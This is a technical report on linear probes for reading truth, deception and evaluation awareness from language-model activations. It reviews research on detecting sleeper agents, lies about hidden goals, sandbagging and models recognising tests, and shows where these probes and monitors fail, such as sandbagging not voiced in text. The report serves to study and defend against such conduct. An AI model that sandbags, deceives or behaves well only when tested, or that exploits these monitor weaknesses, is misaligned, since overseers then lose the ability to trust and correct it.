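# Using probes to find internal signals that persist across input domains and model layers

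## What a probe is and what it means for a signal to persist

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of the text the network is processing, such as whether a sentence is true, whether it is grammatical, or whether a chatbot's answer is a lie. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed while they train the probe. If the probe predicts the property on new examples, the network's internal activity must carry some information about that property or about something correlated with it.

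Most researchers hope to show something stronger, that the network has an internal feature for truth or deception and that the probe has located it. A common argument is that the signal persists across many kinds of input, many layers and different fitting methods, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of any one input type, layer or method. Whether this argument works depends on which artifacts each kind of persistence can rule out.

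### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied statements like "The city of Paris is in France", mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. At each layer, this model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. If each word and the final full stop are one token each, the sentence has eight tokens and yields 256 activations, and anyone training a probe has to choose which of them to use.

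Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of work on model internals, both parts add their output to the vector already in place:

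activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The activation at layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus what each of the ten layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it is the usual place to attach a probe. Whatever layer 4 adds is still present at later layers unless one of them cancels it, so neighbouring layers have similar activations for reasons unrelated to truth or any other property of interest.

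At each position in the text, these models can attend only to that position and earlier ones. The activations at "Paris" therefore can't reflect whether the whole statement is true, because "France" comes later. Poulis and colleagues take activations from the closing full stop, which comes after everything else in the statement. They follow earlier work, including *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped activations between true and false statements and found that those at the end of the sentence influenced whether the model labelled the statement true or false.

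### The linear probe

The simplest probe assigns one weight to each number in the activation, multiplies, adds up, and adds a constant. Writing h for the activation, w for the weights and b for the constant, the score is

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

and the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from true statements (label 1) and false ones such as "The city of Paris is in Australia" (label 0), then adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation first, which lets them drop b. Geometrically, w is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the probe direction, and the score measures how far along the arrow an activation lies.

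With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred statements, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training examples, even a random one, so it has to be tested on statements held out of training. A standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores above a randomly picked negative one. If two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −0.3, then three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round.

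The method goes back about a decade. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers in image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a deep image network, the probes' error rate fell from 0.94 after the first block they measured to 0.31 after the last, with almost no increases along the way.

This happens even though a deeper layer can hold no more information about what is in an image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. A probe's score therefore reflects how accessible a property is, not how much information about it exists. They also found that the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits were useful before any training. Random weights alone cut the probes' error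 from 8% to 2%, so a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

Over the next few years, as Barez and colleagues recount, linguists and computer scientists used probes to catalogue what language models encode, from parts of speech to sentence length. Truth became a target in 2022 with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and searched, without labels, for a direction along which the two versions were consistently opposed. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on labelled statements with impressive accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which raised early doubts about whether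 truth signals persist.

### Concepts as directions

Linear probes are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. If this is right, the direction a probe learns for truth might match the direction the network uses to represent it.

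The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis claims that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version claims that some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. The strong version is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) describes a further limit. A plain sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same in every order, yet a small network can learn to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7, so it must store the order in some other way. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

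Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in it, definition of the feature, and dataset. Their survey shows how much the definition matters with the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, and the probes were 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%, because the model already contained the information in that form.

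In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way a network trained to predict text could develop a direction for truth. They built a one-layer model and trained it on data in which true statements tend to accompany other true statements, and false statements other false ones. In such data, whether the text so far is true helps predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later came to separate true from false statements linearly. This result makes a truth direction plausible, but it does not show that any given probe has found one.

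### Decodable, common in form, and used

If a probe separates true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.99, a researcher might conclude that truth can be decoded from the activations, that the network represents truth in the same form across subjects, or that the network uses this representation to produce its output. Papers often move from one of these claims to another, although each needs different evidence.

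Decodability is the most modest claim. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines it relative to a family of readouts and a tolerance for error, so "truth is decodable at layer 12" is short for something like "a linear probe can recover it there to this accuracy". Even perfect decoding doesn't establish what the score measures, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it praises the food and 0 otherwise. Compare the scores T and T + 0.5N. On the mixed score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1 and every other review gets at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. Yet the mixed score also changes when only the opinion of the food changes.

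The claim of a common form is that one decoding scheme works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this uniformity and make it one of their requirements for treating an internal state as something like a belief, along with accuracy, logical coherence and use. If truth lay along a single line in activation space but pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, they would count that as two schemes. A network could in principle encode truth along a separate direction for each subject. Probes trained separately on each subject would then succeed, but none would work on the other subjects.

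A model uses information in an activation if its later computation depends on that information. For example, after the word "People", a language model tends to predict "are". If an experimenter edits the activation to represent a singular noun and "is" becomes more likely, this is evidence that the model was relying on its representation of grammatical number. Herrmann and Levinstein note that truth is harder to test this way, because accurate beliefs are equally useful to an honest speaker and a liar, who behave quite differently. Decoding information from an activation does not show that the model uses it, since the activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Only an intervention can distinguish these leftovers from information that affects later computation.

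### Three kinds of persistence

In this report, a signal is persistent if the same property can be read in several domains, at several layers, and with several kinds of probe. Each condition addresses a different reason to doubt a probe's result.

Testing for persistence across domains is meant to rule out confounds, which are features of the training examples that correlate with the label and that the probe may detect instead. A domain is a family of inputs with a shared topic, format or situation, such as statements about cities or role-play dialogues. If a probe trained on statements about cities relied on something specific to them, it should fail on statements about Spanish vocabulary. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect one type of grammatical error also detected others. Probes did better on the type they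 were trained on, by 6.64% on average at the final region of the sentence, so the signal generalized, but not perfectly.

Checking many layers reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real signal. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports only the best one has had 32 chances to get a good result by luck, and a signal that appears at a single layer may also be a temporary by-product of some other computation. But a signal can persist through many layers and still fail in a closely related domain. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements like the one about Paris, and from layer 4 onwards the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", however, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, because they classified true negations as false and false ones as true. Marks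 and Tegmark had suggested that such a reversal can happen when a probe responds to how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, which tracks truth in plain statements but falsehood in negated ones. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared and the probes worked on both kinds of statement, which shows that a signal can also hold across domains at some layers and not at others.

The remaining possible source of error is the probe itself. Fitting methods differ in how they weigh correlated features, and a flexible non-linear probe may compute the property from other information in the activation. If probes with different assumptions agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, though they can all be wrong. Klein fitted 70 probes for service sentiment in restaurant reviews, using three families of linear method at seven depths of the model Qwen2.5-7B, on training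 data in which opinions of food and service matched nine times out of ten. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.966 on test data with the same correlation, and 37 of the 70 came within 0.01 of it. On reviews where the two opinions conflicted, those 37 scored between 0.44 and 0.69.

Of the three kinds of persistence, persistence across domains seems to deserve the most weight. Probes of different kinds, and probes at different layers, usually learn from the same labelled examples, so a confound in those examples will affect all of them. None of the three involves intervening on the model, so none by itself tests whether the model uses the signal.

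### Reading inputs that nobody labelled

This matters because probes are most promising for data unlike their training data, where the labels aren't already known. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that researchers can train and test truth probes only on settled, unambiguous claims, because they need to know the right answers. Among such claims, the true ones are also the ones that are widely believed and easy to verify online. The interesting questions are unsettled, and a probe can be trusted on them only if the signal it reads has the same form in settled and unsettled claims.

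Deception is especially hard to label, because the label may depend on the model rather than the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) considers two models that give the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. One was trained to have this goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other is telling the truth. A reader could not tell from the transcripts which model is lying. Models also rarely deceive unprompted, so there are few natural examples to learn from. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes mostly on falsehoods that contradict something stated earlier in the same conversation, where anyone can check the label, and relied on the signal to carry over to hidden goals. It did for this pair of models, with an AUROC of 0.995.

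Engineers who run probes in commercial products face a simpler version of the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they use. But existing designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training directly on long prompts increased the computing resources required more than tenfold. The change in length was enough to create a new domain, even though the topic and the definition of a harmful request stayed the same.

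## Building the labelled data and choosing where to read

Prompt length is one of many features that can differ between a probe's training data and its later inputs. A probe may pick up any confound in its training set, so the examples, labels and tokens chosen before fitting determine much of what it can detect.

### What the label means

A "truth probe" may track what is true in the world, what the model believes, or what the model says. These usually match for simple facts and a helpful model, and when they do, you can't tell from the training labels which one the probe has learned.

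Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the true value and the required answer can differ. The prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true value and the required answer are the same, so training a probe on either set of labels gives the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true value must have an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the required answer.

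One model in the study, a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded for lying to rivals, lied on every rival trial in the test. On those trials, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the final layer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, always with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still present, although the near-zero score could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide it. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. And since the prompt states the flag's value, these probes may be detecting a retained copy of it rather than a belief.

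A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector needs labels for the model's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took these labels from the model's default answers. They asked the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and discarded questions it answered incorrectly. If the model then contradicted its default answer while playing a flat-earther, they counted the new answer as a lie.

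Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why labels like this are open to dispute. A model playing a character may be following an instruction to write fiction, with no intention of misleading anyone. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case contradicting an earlier answer is honest. Even a model that reliably gives false answers may not be deceiving in the sense that worries safety researchers. If fine-tuning has taught it to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, for example, it may have learned a reflex. To tell whether a model is deceiving in that sense, researchers would have to vary the situation and see how its behaviour changes.

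Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that role-played falsehoods aren't clear cases of deception, but defend their label by arguing that users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. That seems reasonable for a monitor of false statements. But a probe that passes their test detects departures from the default assistant's views, and calling it a deception detector would require more evidence.

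A truth probe may also track what the model believes, even when its training labels were facts. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes were trained on supplied true and false statements and then applied to the model's own answers. Their scores could diverge from the answers' correctness, but they helped predict whether the model would retract an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted after the first turn of a conversation and then frozen. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score changed with the answer the model held after the user's next message.

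### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two examples that differ, as far as possible, only in the labelled property. In 2024 Anthropic trained probes on short matched pairs to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears. One such pair was the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and then "no". Probes trained on pairs like this reached AUROCs above 0.99, even though the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

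"Yes" and "no" differ in many ways besides the one of interest, and the probe direction reflects all of them. Von Klinski and colleagues built a similar probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and tested it on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It separated the assistant's correct answers from the falsehoods of role-played characters with an AUROC of only 0.549.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried two richer kinds of training data. One consists of responses to role-play scenarios. The other consists of pairs in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The statement's wording can't reveal the label, but the instruction always does, and later tokens can carry information about the instruction.

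### The model's own outputs or supplied text

Researchers can let the model write the text for the labelled data, or insert text from elsewhere as if the model had written it. The model's own outputs are closer to what a monitor would process in use, but the prompt that made the model lie often reveals the label. Researchers can keep the prompt the same for both labels if they supply the text, but the model might never have produced those sentences.

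Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset of 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as the default assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B's own answers, most of the earlier probes they tested reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both true and false answers after the character prompt, the AUROC of the probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of another probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

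That second probe failed a different test. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?", told the model to put its answer in square brackets, and supplied either a correct answer in the wrong brackets or an incorrect answer in square brackets. The probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.032, so it almost always ranked the incorrect answers that followed the instruction above the correct answers that didn't. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance. Since models normally follow instructions when they answer truthfully, truthfulness and instruction-following probably occurred together in the training data.

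Von Klinski and colleagues added examples to their own probe's training data in which the system prompt tells the model to give wrong answers, and labelled every answer by its factual correctness. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as expected, since its training data was designed to remove that confound. Its AUROC of 0.976 on the character prompts is more informative because no such characters appeared in training.

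The format around a statement can also affect a probe's score. A truth probe trained on bare statements scored 0.628 on the characters' own answers, while one trained on the same statements as chat replies scored 0.899, although the second probe also read a different token. Probes trained on plain text can still work in chat format. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), they ranked true statements above false ones with AUROCs of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B.

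### Which token to read, and whether to average

For a short statement, the last token is a natural choice, and which token it is seems to matter little. Poulis and colleagues used prompts that asked whether a statement was correct, and ended them with either a colon or a full stop. The probe directions for the two endings were closely aligned, especially at later layers, although asking about correctness can itself change the direction.

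Longer texts have no such obvious place to read. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that the truth signal always reaches the last token. It also notes that a probe trained only on true and false statements confidently classifies words like "the city of", before the sentence contains a claim. It proposes adding a third label, "neither", and using a probe that searches for the informative tokens. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a separate algorithm to find the short answer inside a long response, then probes the answer's first and last tokens and the tokens just before and after it. Von Klinski and colleagues instead read the marker that ends the model's turn, which has little meaning of its own and is identical in every example.

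The alternative is to average over many tokens. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the activations or the scores, because

w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_T)/T

where h₁ to h_T are the activations at the T tokens. Averaging can dilute a brief signal. If five tokens in a 100-token response score 2 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.1. It also gives weight to features spread over the whole text, such as its layout.

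The two methods can give quite different results on the same model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal separating test prompts from ordinary requests in six models. In Nemotron3-49B, the last token separated them with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly at chance after that. When the researchers averaged over tokens, the middle layers separated the test prompts from ordinary requests too.

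### The evaluation-awareness probes of 2025

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. It matters because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. It is also a clear example of how training data determine what a probe learns.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They drew on five sources of multiple-choice questions:

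- 203 direct questions about whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation;
- 280 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which ask whether a given prompt comes from testing or deployment;
- 538 questions that contrast textbook reasoning problems with real user requests;
- 612 true-or-false questions about simple facts;
- 157 questions whose correct choice depends on whether the model is in a test.

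They used the second source in two ways, comparing correct with incorrect answers and "testing" with "deployment" answers, which made six training sets. For each set and each of 80 layers, they built a probe by subtracting the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other and scaling the result to length 1. This gave 480 probes. They scored each prompt by averaging a probe's output over all the prompt's tokens.

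For each training set, Nguyen and colleagues kept the layer that best separated test prompts from deployment prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset. The six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on that dataset. They preferred the probe built from direct questions, which scored 0.816 and generalized best to other datasets. A random direction with matched statistics scored 0.517 at the same layer, while prompt length alone scored 0.584 and a count of special characters scored 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not exploiting spurious correlations.

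These controls provide only limited support. The random direction shows that not every direction works, although it wasn't chosen through a search over 80 layers. Length and special characters are only two of the ways a benchmark question can differ from a user's request, and the researchers noticed that the probe tended to misclassify users' requests that resembled benchmark maths problems. The probe built from true-or-false questions about facts, which had nothing to do with testing, scored 0.795.

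### Separating format from context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's context (evaluation or deployment) independently of its format (structured benchmark question or free-form text). A language model rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, keeping the original task. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original requests, and removed answers that the rewriting had accidentally included.

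She first trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from free-form requests. She then trained probes on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that the layer 24 probes classified as evaluation. Other layers gave similar results.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
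|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational text from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. Requests rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark structure stayed at about 0%, so formal language wasn't the cause.

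It is less clear what the second probe learned. Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same data. All the deployment prompts in that data began as requests from one collection of chats, and all the evaluation prompts came from a few named datasets, so the probe may have learned to tell these sources apart. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, so either the probe doesn't detect evaluation in general or the model doesn't represent these prompts as tests.

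### When the text gives the behaviour away

Other behaviours also leave evidence in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In many test sets, the behaviour is requested in the system prompt or discussed in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

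They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. The probes scored 0.58 for bias on these models, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89. Changing the model may account for some of the drop, but 0.51 is practically chance. A probe that works only when the text mentions sandbagging adds little to a monitor that reads the text.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did something similar for evaluation awareness. They wanted to label each prompt by whether the model recognised the test, which can't be determined from the prompt's source. Asking the model isn't a reliable way to find out either, because the question is itself a cue. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified evaluations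 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When they told the model it was not being evaluated, the symbol's frequency fell below 1% on nearly every dataset where they tried this. Telling the model it was being evaluated usually raised the frequency sharply. The symbol therefore tracks the idea of evaluation, but without such hints it depends mainly on whether a prompt looks like a test question, not on suspicion about the request's purpose.

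They then built ten linear probes on the original model and applied them to the trained one at 11 positions, from the start of the prompt to the answer. The best position was just before the model began to reason. The best probe there was trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test, and it had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets. Probes built from contrasting prompts scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

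Heidari and colleagues, by contrast, found AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, using probes built from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". One of Donnelly and colleagues' weak probes came from the same earlier work. However, Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe could tell a benchmark from a collection of user chats, which is an easier task if the two look different. Different models, and the step from original to trained model, may also explain part of the gap.

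### How a direction depends on its prompt

Even when the task text is fixed, researchers must choose the wording that presents it as a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and wrapped the same text in each. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 probe directions per model. Following earlier studies, he scored each direction by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

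Noël then asked whether larger models score higher, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When he paired one evaluation framing with each of three deployment framings, the correlations between score and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when he recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

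*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used Nguyen and colleagues' contrasting questions, again averaged over tokens, and found that scores rise with model size. A later study found the opposite. Both correlations lie within the range that Noël produced by changing the framing alone. The only correction he could apply to the positive result was for choosing the best layer, and the correlation remained positive, falling from 0.600 to 0.561.

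The directions also changed. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same framing but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. For two different framings it was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Collecting more items would therefore make the direction very precise but no less specific to its wording. The usual test set also has a problem, because a classifier given only which words occur in a prompt separates its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

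### What to vary, hold fixed and record

The first thing to vary is the wording that expresses the label. Noël estimates that it takes about nine framings to rank models reliably, on a generous assumption about how much the models really differ. Any feature that might stand in for the label should vary independently of it, as format does in Devbunova's design. Jayabahu applies the same principle to the model's output. On every trial, Jayabahu changes the letters that stand for 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a letter.

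A matched comparison should keep the task text, prompt length and reading position the same. A comparison between prompts or training stages should also keep the probe the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions for the game and trained a new probe for each. The AUROCs of these probes on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the instruction where the new probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986, though both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

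The record should include the model's answers, broken down by the correct answer. Two of Jayabahu's models seemed to lie to rivals about half the time, but they gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag. The record should also include details that papers tend to leave out, such as which layers were searched, which tokens were left out of the average, whether long prompts were cut short, and how line breaks were encoded. Noël tried 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description, and the choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor he measured. The code released with one study contained two ways of formatting the prompt and no record of which one produced the published numbers. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was about two standard deviations above a shuffled-label control under one format, but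 only 0.18 standard deviations above it under the other.

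## Kinds of probe and what each assumes

Two fitting methods can return quite different directions from the same examples, layer and token, because they make different assumptions about how activations vary. In the formulas below, h is an activation, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative training examples. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, among examples with the same label.

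### Difference in means and discriminant analysis

The simplest probe direction runs from one class average to the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

This difference in means needs no optimisation and has no settings to tune. It would be the best linear direction if activations scattered equally in all directions around their class average, but real activations don't. It typically fails by picking up everything else that differs on average between the two groups. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several properties, such as awareness of evaluation. The raw mean differences nearly all lay along one line, because they mostly reflected a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Probes trained to classify gave almost perpendicular directions for the same properties, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B.

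Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

LDA reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. It assumes that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance Σ for both classes. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that the squared terms of the two distributions then cancel, so the log-odds of the label are exactly w·h + b. If the assumption holds and Σ is known, no classifier can do better.

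### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. The class averages differ by (1, 0), so they differ only on x₁. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

Directions can be compared by their separation, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) calls this the discriminability index. For normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

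The difference in means is (1, 0), so its score is just x₁. The averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a separation of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.76.

For LDA, multiplying (1, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives (1, −0.8)/0.36. Only the direction matters, so the score is x₁ − 0.8x₂. The class averages are still 1 apart, since x₂ has the same average in both classes. But the variance within a class is now

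1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

and the standard deviation is 0.6. The separation rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88. The ordinary cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.64 = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

LDA uses x₂ because x₂ measures the noise in x₁. Within each class, when x₂ is 1 above its average, x₁ tends to be 0.8 above its own. Subtracting 0.8x₂ from x₁ removes that part of the noise and leaves the class difference intact. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good diagnostic model corrects for age, even though age alone does not predict the disease.

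*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for this two-coordinate case. If the correlation is c and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). A large probe weight is therefore not evidence that its coordinate carries the label. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) calls the weight vector a filter for this reason, and points out that its direction depends largely on the noise it has to cancel.

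### What sample size does to the covariance

LDA depends on an accurate estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. For activations with 3,072 dimensions, Σ has about 4.7 million separate entries, and inverting it amplifies errors in directions where the estimated variance is too small. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 examples, the estimated variances would range from 0.37 to 1.94. With the 1.22 million examples they used for Llama-3.2-3B, they would range from 0.90 to 1.10. On their task of judging whether the model's own trivia answers were correct, LDA's AUROC rose from 0.557 with 20,000 examples to 0.610 with the full set.

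Few projects have a million labelled examples. One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated correlations toward zero. Full shrinkage sets them all to zero, which lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65 in Bhandari and colleagues' data. Another remedy is to estimate Σ only within the main directions of variation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the top 200 principal components, which cuts the number of entries to 20,100 but discards any signal outside those components. When Bhandari and colleagues kept only 64 directions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, their probe retained 85% of its above-chance AUROC on the training benchmark, but only 56% on a benchmark of obscure facts.

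### Logistic regression and its penalty

Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, only that the log-odds of the label are linear in the activation. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it finds the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + ‖w‖²/(2C)

where the first Σ is a sum over training examples. The second term is the penalty, and a smaller C makes it stronger. Without it, the method has a typical failure in high dimensions. When some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the weights grow without limit and w settles on the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary. Marks and Tegmark warn that even without any confound this direction can tilt away from the one that represents truth, to reduce interference from an unrelated feature. That is what LDA does in the example above.

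The penalty limits how far the probe's direction tilts away from the difference in means. If each class has the same number of examples, a very strong penalty brings the direction close to that difference. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data, no penalty and equal class covariances, the direction is the same as LDA's. The choice of C, which sets the penalty's strength, therefore determines how much the direction depends on the correlations in the training data.

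The same trade-off appears in the two-dimensional example if we also penalize LDA by adding 1 to both variances before the inversion. The direction becomes (1, −0.4). The table shows what happens to each direction if a new domain has the same class difference but a different correlation between x₁ and x₂.

| Direction | AUROC, correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
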